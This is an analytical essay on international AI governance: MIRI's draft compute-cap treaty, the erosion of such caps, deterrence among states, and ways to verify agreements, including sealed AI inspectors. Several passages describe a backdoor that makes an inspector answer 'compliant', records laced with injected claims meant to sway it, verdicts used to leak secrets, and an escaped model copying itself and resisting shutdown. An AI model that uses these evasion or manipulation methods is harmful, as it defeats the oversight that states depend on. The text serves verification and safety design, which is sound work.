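Software is an unusually favourable case because a defender can copy a repair to millions of machines within hours. In biology, researchers have to find a treatment, test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that is very good at predicting protein structures but still might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers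 currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. If so, a defender might need to be far more capable than the attacker, and preventing access to dangerous materials may work better than trying to cure their effects.

Persuasion has no clear equivalent of a software repair. A social media company can remove fake accounts, but it can't correct a false belief in everyone who has read their messages. A weaker AI might still help trace who controls the accounts, since this depends more on records and legal access than on winning an argument with a more persuasive system.

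## Can limits stop stronger systems from being built, and what would AI add?

As with biological threats, governments could try to prevent dangerous AI by controlling what people need to make it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, large data centres, and researchers who know how to use them. If a coalition controlled all of these, nobody could build a system stronger than the coalition allowed, and its stabilizing system would never have to counter one.

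A weak system is good enough for this strategy as long as the limits stop stronger systems from being built. But governments have restricted dangerous technologies before without help from AI, so it isn't obvious that the strategy needs a stabilizing system.

### A draft treaty

MIRI, which now campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, has written a treaty to postpone AI that is substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the limits would have to apply everywhere.

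The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would work out the details, and in an emergency its director could tighten a limit for thirty days without waiting for the Council. Other countries would have a reason to join because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members.

The treaty sets these limits on training:

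- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** members ban new training runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the cap is below what developers were already using in 2025.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** developers need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** developers need no permission.
- **Further training of older models:** members ban runs above 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed the main cap by mid-2025. Many were open-weight, so governments could not stop people from running them, but they could prevent large modifications.

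The treaty would require any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Members would have to register these clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

The limit of 16 is based on how long a hidden cluster would take to reach the training cap. Scher and colleagues also used these times to decide which clusters to look for first.

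| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last target is later than the treaty's own 120-day deadline because the drafters expect the smallest clusters to be hard to find. They deliberately set the cap low, so someone who reaches it has not necessarily built anything dangerous. A run 100 times larger would take 10,000 H100s almost four months.

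If one member accuses another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council can then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The other members promise not to retaliate. A country can leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be a target of Protective Actions afterwards.

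These rules are much stronger against small countries than against the two founders, which are the strongest AI powers. Because the Council decides by consensus, either founder could block an inspection of its own sites. The other could then accept the block or take Protective Actions alone, so the treaty between them ultimately depends on their threats against each other.

### Which steps need AI?

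Governments could start enforcing this treaty without any new AI. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and power supply. To find smaller ones, officials can examine sales records, interview technicians and send inspectors. New chips are easier to track because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Sanctions and military action don't require AI either. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

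AI could help most with finding small clusters. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so satellites and power companies would not detect them. Smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, according to Scher and colleagues. Even the lower figure would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16. Tracing the chips means comparing invoices, customs forms and repair records from many countries, which AI could do on a much larger scale than human auditors.

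In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that treaty designers have paid too little attention to stopping people from acquiring chips and other resources, and to finding resources already outside a system of control. They found that existing proposals concentrate on keeping resources from escaping such a system.

But an AI that sifts records will also raise false alarms. Suppose 100,000 buildings could contain a small cluster and ten of them do. An AI that flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would narrow the search to about 1,009 addresses. A national police force could visit them all, but the treaty allows foreign inspectors only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If they chose addresses from the list at random, they would find a hidden cluster about once every five or six years.

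AI could also monitor many sites at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. AI could pick out the few minutes of video that an inspector needs to see.

AI would do less to speed up the response to a violation. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the training cap in 28 hours, long before the five days allowed for an explanation are over. An AI might assemble the evidence in minutes, but officials would still have to decide whether to believe it and what to do. They might save more time by fitting chips with a remote off-switch, which the treaty allows.

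Cheaper monitoring could still make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier AI while the supply of computing power keeps growing. A country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the paused frontier, so its rival has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last until about month 19, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost month 32. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, but a system that only made monitoring cheaper could add a year to an agreement.

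A coalition could also avoid most of this monitoring by destroying the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this option because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Better monitoring therefore lets people keep using AI chips that a more cautious coalition might destroy.

The treaty would also limit the coalition's own AI. A stabilizing system would have to be an existing model, a small new one, or one that the technical body exempts from the cap. An existing or small model may be enough for comparing shipping records. But if the coalition needed a stronger system, it would have to persuade its members that the exemption was not a way around the ban.

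### How a compute cap erodes

A cap on compute limits how much calculation developers use, but they keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) cites estimates of this factor from 3 to 60. If the factor is g, a training run at the cap after t years achieves what took g^t times as much compute at the start.

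| Years under a fixed cap | Efficiency grows 3 times a year | Efficiency grows 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 |

At the slower rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would be equivalent to a run of 2.43 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, about 60 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. At the faster rate, it would be equivalent to a run today of almost 7,800 times the cap.

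The coalition could lower the cap each year. To keep the same limit on ability for five years at the slower rate, it would have to reduce the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in three days. After three years, the limit on unregistered clusters would also have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one, so police would be looking for single chips and eventually for ordinary home computers.

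Koopmanschap and Barten call the level of compute at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". A stabilizing system could lower that level by helping inspectors find smaller clusters, but the benefit would be temporary. Finding clusters one-ninth as large as before would gain two years if efficiency triples every year, or about 15 months if it grows sixfold a year.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the necessary compute by a factor of about 7, which is nearly two years of progress at the slower rate. But these rates were measured in an industry that was free to run large experiments and share the results. Progress might slow under a cap even if research remained legal, though nobody knows by how much.

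### Restricting research

The drafters concluded that limiting chips was not enough and that governments would have to restrict research too. The restrictions would cover research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, new ways of making those chips, and ways to train one model across many separate sites. A thousand unregistered clusters of 16 H100s could together reach the cap in less than a day if they worked perfectly as a single machine.

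The technical body would sort this research into work that may continue under supervision and work that members must ban. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them and keep track of where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance. But a country that wanted to stop every useful idea would have to watch far more people, because about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics.

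The drafters admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The boundary would be hard to draw, because a method that helps a medical model learn from fewer scans might also help a general one. Scientists would lose freedom to publish, and patients might wait longer for treatments that better AI would have helped discover. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional when applied to private citizens. The powers needed to monitor researchers could also be abused.

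A stabilizing system could search papers and computer code for banned methods. It would be much less useful against a small group that keeps a good idea to itself. Barnett points out that restrictions on human researchers become far less effective if AI systems can do the research themselves. The coalition would then have to watch what existing models are doing, as well as what people are training.

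### Deterrence without a treaty

States might restrain each other without a formal agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to build superintelligence, so no state would expect to succeed. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

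A rival might begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then turn to open cyberattacks, and bomb a data centre only as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. They contrast it with Yudkowsky's idea of using advanced AI to destroy all GPUs, since states can already threaten AI projects with existing tools. They suggest AI-assisted inspections to make the arrangement more stable, but the threat doesn't depend on the inspections.

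This deterrence has an advantage over a treaty, because a government that doubts AI could escape human control may still fear a rival with superintelligence. But it works only if each state can see what the others are doing and interfere in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several ways this could fail. States need clear red lines they can monitor. A very large training run might be such a line, but a research breakthrough would be much harder to see. Governments may be too slow to develop methods of sabotage, and nobody knows whether they could sabotage the same project repeatedly. A company that loses one training run may be able to restore a backup and continue.

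Security at AI projects also has to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, who might steal a dangerous model, but weak enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage the projects. It would be difficult to keep security at this level on purpose, and every improvement in defence would make it harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the projects' vulnerability as useful, but their owners have every reason to remove it.

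*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes this objection further, arguing that AI might improve surveillance inside a project so much that covert sabotage becomes impossible, and that better security might also stop cyberattacks. States could then stop the project only with missiles, so they would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. This creates a conflict between two uses of a stabilizing system. If a coalition's AI makes software much harder to attack, it protects hospitals and power grids, but the same methods would protect a secret superintelligence project from sabotage.

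Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a moratorium would last without the threat of force. MIRI's treaty addresses that problem with its Protective Actions, so both plans depend on states being willing to attack. The treaty adds agreed limits, inspections and a chance to explain before any attack. Barnett worries that leaders might not be willing to use force, although he thinks leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI projects would probably act against others.

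### If a stronger system already exists

Limits on training don't stop anyone from running a model that already exists. It may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. Barnett puts the largest open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so a model of that size could run on a cluster that the treaty doesn't require anyone to register.

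The treaty lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, its drafters thought those models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved considerably since then, and some can now take control of fairly well-protected simulated networks. A coalition that adopted the treaty today might have to monitor from the start how people use existing models, which the drafters hoped to avoid because it is harder and more intrusive than monitoring training.

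If a company admits that it has trained a dangerous model and promises to delete it, its rivals have no reliable way to confirm the deletion. Training normally produces many copies on different machines, and an employee may have taken one before the inspectors arrived. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. The coalition could monitor the company's data centres and staff for years, but it might never be sure that every copy was gone.

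Control over chips would still limit what a hidden copy could do. If each copy needs 16 H100s, a data centre with 100,000 of them could run 6,250 copies, while an unregistered cluster of 16 could run only one. That copy would work much more slowly than the whole group, and its owner would need more chips to train a large successor. But one copy might be enough to help design a biological weapon, or to discover training methods that need far less compute.

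A published model would be even harder to contain, and one that can operate without people would be worse still. It might rent or steal computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when someone tries to shut it down. Barnett cites a report from RAND, an American research organisation, that considers extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

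A weaker stabilizing system could repair vulnerable computers, look for stolen processing power and help investigators trace payments. This might slow a stronger AI's spread and limit the damage. But the stronger AI could use methods the weaker one can't recognise. If the search stopped finding copies, the coalition couldn't tell whether they were gone or better hidden.

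## Can a trustworthy AI verify that states keep an agreement on AI?

Limits on training do little if nobody can tell whether states obey them. Suppose two rivals agree to a cap, and an inspector from one visits a data centre in the other. She can count the 20,000 AI chips running there, but she can't see what they are calculating. They might be answering customers' questions, forecasting the weather or training a forbidden model. To find out, she would have to examine the programs, data and models on the chips. Her hosts would refuse, because anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model, and the files may also contain private messages or military plans.

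Each state therefore has to show that its chips run only permitted work without revealing what the work is. States have traditionally relied on inspectors, cameras and spies to verify agreements, and the sealed AI inspector described earlier would add to these.

### Four claims to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that an inspector would need to confirm:

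1. The state really did the work it declared.
2. That work follows the rules.
3. The state did no other large-scale work on the chips it declared.
4. The state has no large hidden clusters of chips.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 20% of the time, the state will build a hidden cluster, and its chance of being caught will be 20%. An AI that reads confidential records would help most with checking whether declared work follows the rules, but it can't read the records of a data centre that nobody has found.

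The methods that Baker and his co-authors propose are also meant to detect violations that require thousands of chips running for several months. MIRI's draft treaty would require registration of clusters as small as 16 H100s, so even if all the methods worked, inspectors might miss many violations of the treaty.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually check these claims in six largely independent ways, which they call layers. Their RAND working paper draws on published research and interviews with 18 experts, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

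| Layer | What it could reveal | How a state might evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | Break the chip's security, or plant a flaw during manufacture | Basic versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't match the declared work | Encrypt the traffic, or keep the work where the taps can't see it | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
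| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of samples | Declared work that never happened, or activity it can't explain | Forge results that survive a re-run, or keep violations small | Some of the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows | Use a small, loyal and closely watched team | Could start quickly |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Rehearse a consistent story | Could start quickly |
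| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Counter-intelligence | Already in use |

Security features inside the chips would give the most detailed evidence. A chip with *secure boot* runs only approved system software, which could produce a signed record of each job, linking the result to the exact model, data and code. An inspector could check the signature without seeing the contents. But the signature depends on a secret key stored in the chip, so a state that extracted the key could sign false records.

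Researchers have often broken chips' built-in security features. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies. Engineers usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore favour putting a simpler security processor next to each existing chip. A sealed case would enclose both and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could check the chip's memory against the declared work, but both states would have to trust that nobody had hidden a weakness in the case or the processor.

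Inspectors can check a training run without trusting the original chips by repeating samples of the calculation on their own. Suppose a company divides the record of a training run into 10,000 segments and forges 1% of them. If inspectors repeat 300 segments chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one forgery. But if the company needs to forge only one segment, the inspectors' chance of picking it falls to 3%. A state might also invent results that look right when inspectors repeat the calculation, and researchers have no complete defence against this.

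Inspectors can use sensors to look for work that the state left out of its records, but the measurements are imprecise. If inspectors can't account for 5% of the activity at a site with 100,000 H100s, 5,000 chips might be doing undeclared work. At the rate assumed in MIRI's treaty, those chips could reach the treaty's training cap in a little over two days.

Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology, and large projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI credited 287 of its people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 95%. With only 20 people, it would be 18%, so this layer will weaken if AI takes over more of the research. Baker and his co-authors suggest that states could require automated engineers to refuse to help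 with violations and to report them. Somebody could remove that behaviour, but they would then be another possible whistleblower.

The layers also protect one another. For example, a state needs engineers to corrupt a chip's security features, and one of them may reveal the plan. However, many of the technical methods have not yet faced serious attacks, so the six layers may provide much less protection than they appear to.

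### Making forbidden work impractical

Inspectors would need less access to secrets if the chips could do permitted work but not forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart examine one way to do this, which is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate. The limit would slow a large training run, because its many groups must constantly share updates to the model. It would interfere less with answering text questions, because a group doing that mostly needs to receive questions and send answers.

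Scher and Thiergart based their estimates on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with groups of 128 H100s. In ordinary training, each group would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. Answering text questions would take at most about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. More efficient training methods could narrow the difference, so they also considered a version that needs only about 13 megabytes a second. Their illustrative limit of 125 kilobytes a second would still slow that version about a hundredfold.

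Inspectors could enforce the limit by checking the cables and network equipment and watching them with cameras. Neither they nor an AI would need to read any code. But at 125 kilobytes a second, loading the Llama model onto a group of chips would take 75 days, so operators would need occasional periods of faster access. The limit might also prevent people from using AI for images and video. And developers could switch to methods that use most of their compute to generate text for a model to learn from, which the limit would allow.

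Communication limits are therefore a promising way to check one simple rule for as long as current training methods remain in use. Checking a rule about a model's training data or how people use the model would still require a person or machine to inspect confidential files.

### An inspector that forgets

Suppose two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. They could each tell a trusted friend how much they have, and the friend would name the richer one and keep the amounts secret. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using an AI model in place of the friend. The millionaires would agree on the model, the question, the format of the inputs and the permitted answers, which here are only "first" and "second".

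Cryptographers can solve the millionaires' problem without a trusted friend by computing on encrypted numbers. Such methods become impractical when the inputs are thousands of pages of code and documents and the question has no exact mathematical form. Shumailov and his co-authors, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, give the example of a regulator that suspects a company of storing customers' data carelessly. The company lets a model both sides have agreed on read its code and database settings, and the model may answer only "YES" or "NO".

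Two states could adapt this to an AI treaty as follows:

1. They choose a model that both have examined. They also agree on its question, such as whether a company's records show any training run above the cap, and on which records it may read.
2. They inspect the machine that will run it. Shumailov and his co-authors imagine engineers X-raying the hardware and comparing the images with the blueprints, then placing it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.
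3. The inspected state supplies its records, together with a cryptographic fingerprint of them. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the records later, but it doesn't reveal what they contain.
4. The model reads the records and gives a verdict. A separate program blocks every output except "compliant" and "violation".
5. The operators cut the power. The machine uses only memory that loses its contents without electricity, so nothing from the records remains.

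The two states can divide control of the test site, so neither has to trust the other with all of it. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" in which the inspecting state supplies the computers and protects them from tampering. The inspected state controls the building, searches everyone who leaves and monitors any outgoing data. The inspecting state can then be confident that the test is genuine, and the inspected state that its secrets stay inside.

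One-word answers can leak a lot of information together, even if each leaks very little. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one item among a million. The states would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the inspector can ask them.

Other kinds of inspector could work in the same sealed room. A conventional program is easy for both sides to check, but its programmers have to anticipate every case. Human inspectors can follow up an odd finding, but their memories can't be erased. Baker and his co-authors cite a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School, *Verification for International AI Governance*, which considers physically isolating volunteer inspectors instead. An AI could follow up odd findings and be erased afterward, though nobody knows when one will be reliable enough.

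### How capable does the inspector have to be?

Some of the work requires no AI. If a company declares that 5,000 H100s trained a model for ten days, a simple program can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, and find that the run could have exceeded MIRI's cap. An AI is useful when the records need interpretation. For example, the company might say that the chips were used to forecast the weather, and the inspector would have to read the code to check whether it looks like a weather model. A system of modest ability could probably do this if the code was clear and nobody had tried to deceive it.

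But language models can fail at checks that look easy. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, 1,000 random networks of between 5 and 25 points. Each point had one of three colours, and the model had to say whether any two connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time and approved 14% of the correct colourings. Current models would probably do much better. Still, Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded more often when the researchers asked it to write a program to do the check.

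This suggests it would be safer for an AI to write the checking program before the inspection, so that experts from both states could read and test it. The program would then examine the secret records, and the AI would deal only with what the program couldn't settle. Both states would need to trust the AI less, because the verdict would depend less on its judgement.

Verification is hardest when a state uses a stronger AI to disguise a forbidden training run as something else. The experiments with hidden backdoors described earlier suggest that a much weaker inspector would usually miss a good disguise. The treaty could reduce this problem by requiring states to submit their work in approved formats and by treating any code the inspector can't understand as a possible violation. The inspected state would then have to make its work easy to check, much as a strong AI has to supply a proof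 to a gatekeeper. Honest companies would have to rewrite unusual programs, and some would be accused of violations because their work was new.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more ambitious system, an "evaluations bot" that the two states would build together. It would run experiments on a rival's model, and even retrain it, to look for dangerous abilities, then report only the result. They rate its feasibility as medium. The bot would need to be much more capable than a system that compares records, and evaluators don't yet have reliable tests for many of the properties it would look for.

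### What both sides would have to trust

An AI inspector can read a state's records perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict if the records are false. If a state submits convincing records of a weather forecast it never ran, the inspector may approve them while the chips train an AI model. The inspector therefore depends on signed chip records, sensors and re-run samples of the computation to check the state's account against what the chips did.

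Someone who controls an AI inspector's training data could teach it to answer "compliant" whenever a rare phrase appears in the records. Checking that the machine is running the agreed model would not reveal this backdoor, because the agreed model contains it. Test violations wouldn't reveal it either, unless one included the phrase. Shumailov and his co-authors assume that somebody has already examined the model and found no backdoors, which is a large assumption when the opponent is a state.

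It helps if the inspecting state trains the model, since that state has no reason to hide its rival's violations. The rival would then worry about false accusations, and might also fear that the model will leak secrets in code by answering "violation" for some workloads and "compliant" for others. A million verdicts could carry at most 125 kilobytes, which is enough for a list of passwords but far too little for a frontier model's weights. To use even a fraction of that capacity, the model would have to make many false accusations, which the rival would notice.

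**Resistance to manipulation.** The state under inspection writes the records that the AI reads, so it could add a comment such as "the joint commission has already approved this run", or a string of meaningless characters that changes the model's answer. Scher and Thiergart expect AI inspectors to need much better resistance to such tricks.

Both states want to examine the model's parameters before they trust it, but a state with its own copy can privately try thousands of disguises until one deceives it. Baker and his co-authors suggest publishing some details of the tests and keeping others secret. The states might also examine several models together and pick one at random on the day of the inspection. A state would then need a disguise that deceived all of them, although models with similar training often share weaknesses.

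Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read, and can issue a signed statement of which program ran. Users have to trust the manufacturer. That may be acceptable for two companies that both buy from Intel and Nvidia, but China would have good reason not to rely on American chips to protect its secrets. A machine may also reveal information through its power use, its radio emissions or the time it takes to answer. These *side channels* are one reason to prefer a sealed room to a remote connection.

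The question the model answers should be precise. Two honest inspectors should agree on whether a run used more than 10²⁴ operations, but they could easily disagree about whether a piece of research makes AI more capable in general. The sample question in the regulator example has this problem because it asks whether a company stores data in a way that "would endanger the customer". If the states agree on vague wording, the model will settle disputes over it according to its training, and both governments may be unable to explain the result to their publics.

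### Prototypes

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working version of Shumailov's idea that ran on an Intel server with one H100 GPU. It used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models answered questions about a private document, found categories shared by several private lists, and searched a private collection of records.

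Protected hardware kept the computer's owner from reading the files, but the model's answers could still reveal secrets. Duddu and He trained the models to resist requests meant to extract protected details. Another model then checked every answer for leaks and rewrote it if necessary. The researchers also made every answer take the same amount of processing so that the timing revealed nothing. During searches, the system read every record in the same order so that an observer couldn't tell which one was relevant.

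Duddu and He report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on tests of general ability. The system also produced signed evidence of which model had processed which inputs. But they used the same kind of model to catch leaks and to judge whether any remained, so the second check may have missed the same leaks as the first. They also did not study side-channel attacks on the hardware, and they assumed that everyone trusted its manufacturers.

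An AI treaty inspector that can output only "compliant" or "violation" would need much less protection against leaking secrets than Duddu and He's models, which wrote answers in ordinary language and could reveal secrets in many forms. But it would face a more serious threat than their system did in testing, where the documents came from public text collections and no intelligence service was trying to deceive it.

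Baker and his co-authors also mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software non-profit, used protected hardware for confidential safety tests. The pilot is encouraging evidence that a government body can test a company's model without either side exposing its secrets. But all three organisations wanted it to succeed, so we can learn little from it about an inspection where one side is trying to cheat.

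### Why an accurate inspector still makes many false accusations

Suppose a country runs 1,000,000 AI workloads a year, and ten of them break the agreement. If the inspector recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of legal workloads, it will find nine of the ten violations but also flag about 1,000 legal workloads. Fewer than one in a hundred of its accusations will be correct.

MIRI's treaty allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so visiting a site for every flag would take about fifty years. Each visit would also expose some of the secrets that the AI inspector was supposed to protect. A second check on the flagged workloads would therefore be very valuable. The table shows what would happen if it were as accurate as the first.

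| Procedure | Violations found | False accusations | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Accuse only if both checks agree, with independent errors | About 8 | About 1 | 89% |
| Accuse only if both checks agree, but 100 legal workloads mislead both | About 8 | About 101 | 7% |
| Accuse if either check finds a violation | About 10 | About 2,000 | 0.5% |

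An independent second check removes nearly all the false accusations and misses only about one more violation. Running the same AI again would not achieve this, because it would probably repeat many of its mistakes. If 100 medical companies used an unusual training method that looks suspicious to every AI inspector, all 100 would fail both checks, and most accusations would still be wrong. Re-running part of the work or comparing it with power measurements would be a better second check, because these methods are likely to fail for different reasons.

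To protect more secrets, the states might release only one verdict for the whole country. With a single check, that verdict would almost certainly be "violation" every year, even if the country obeyed every rule. With two independent checks, the expected number of false accusations is about one a year, so an innocent country would still fail in about 63% of years. To avoid this, the inspector would have to either identify the suspicious workloads, which reveals more, or become much more accurate.

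Companies can usually explain a false accusation if they know what caused it. A sealed inspector makes this difficult, because it gives no reasons and the operators erase its memory. The states could let the inspected company, but not the inspecting state, read a longer explanation inside the room. The company could then correct an innocent mistake, but a company that was cheating could use the same explanation to hide its violations better.

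Most responses to a flag should therefore be mild. Baker and his co-authors suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, a temporary halt at the flagged cluster and eventually partial penalties. Escalating in steps also gives inspectors time to use methods that would be impractical for a million workloads.

These calculations assume that violations are no harder to recognise than the cases used to test the inspector. A state that has practised against a copy of the inspector may disguise all ten violations in a way it knows will work. The detection rate could then fall from 90% to almost zero, while the inspector continued to accuse honest companies.

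### The nuclear precedent

Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem. A detailed measurement of a warhead's radiation can confirm that it contains plutonium, but can also reveal design secrets. Engineers responded with the *information barrier*, a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed limits and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such equipment between 1996 and 2002, although it never entered routine use.

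When a device is used to verify a warhead, the warhead's owner worries that it will record too much, while the inspector worries that it will confirm a warhead when the box is empty. Both can examine the design and test the device on objects whose contents they know. The same approach suits an AI inspector. The states could mix invented violations with the real records and measure how many it finds, without using anyone's secrets.

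The comparison is less helpful for deception. Plutonium gives off radiation whatever its owner declares, though shielding can hide some of it. An AI inspector mostly reads text and code that the inspected state produced and can tailor to mislead it. A radiation device can also follow a few simple rules that experts can check line by line, whereas nobody can fully explain how a language model reaches a verdict. A conventional program that adds up declared computing time is much closer to an information barrier than a general AI model is.

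States have nevertheless accepted considerable intrusion when they thought the danger was great enough. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and let foreign inspectors visit under constant escort. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspector would probably depend on these agencies too, because it can examine only the records and sites that somebody gives it access to.

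## Would rival states accept a slower and safer path?

Two rival states must both want an agreement before a trustworthy inspector can help them verify it. Each would have to give up years of faster progress, and each might think it could win the race instead. The *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) from ARIA, the British government agency that funds Dalrymple's programme, contains a small mathematical model of this choice. Dalrymple used the model to argue that successful research could make cooperation rational even between rivals.

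### The payoffs

Two players each choose once between *safe design* and *mainstream* AI. A state that chooses safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over. A state that chooses mainstream AI accepts no such limit. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1. The remaining payoffs depend on these quantities:

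- The *accident risk* is 0.6% with safe design and 50% with mainstream AI. Dalrymple had no evidence for 50%. He chose it as the least confident figure, halfway between certain disaster and certain safety.
- The *delay* is the number of years that states must restrict themselves to safe design.
- The *interim value* is the share of mainstream AI's economic value that safe design provides during those years.
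- The *loser's share* is what a state keeps if its rival wins, as a fraction of what the winner gets. It is 10% if the winner used mainstream AI. Dalrymple assumed that states would run a safe design for everyone's benefit, so a state that loses to one keeps 99%.
- A safe player has a 5% *chance of winning* against a mainstream one. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.

Benefits that come later count for less, and Dalrymple discounted them by 5.33% a year, a US interest rate at the time. If the delay is T years and the interim value is v, safe design keeps this share of mainstream AI's total value:

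K = v × (1 − d) + d, where d = 1/1.0533^T

With a delay of 10 years, d is 0.595. Dalrymple's most hopeful case has an interim value of 16.9%, so K is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. Most of K comes from the years after the delay, once the restrictions have ended.

If both states choose safe design, each can therefore expect about 0.66. A state that chooses mainstream AI while its rival chooses safe design wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, which leaves 0.475. The 5% chance of losing to a safe design adds about 0.03, for a total of 0.51. If both choose mainstream AI, each gets an average of 0.55 when there is no accident, so it can expect about 0.28. A state that chooses safe design while its rival chooses mainstream AI can expect only 0.08.

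### Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

The delay and the interim value determine what kind of game the two states are playing. The last column below contains the thesis's own payoffs, and the same formulas give the payoffs in the other two columns.

| Expected payoff to a state | 30 years at 3% | 20 years at 5% | 10 years at 16.9% |
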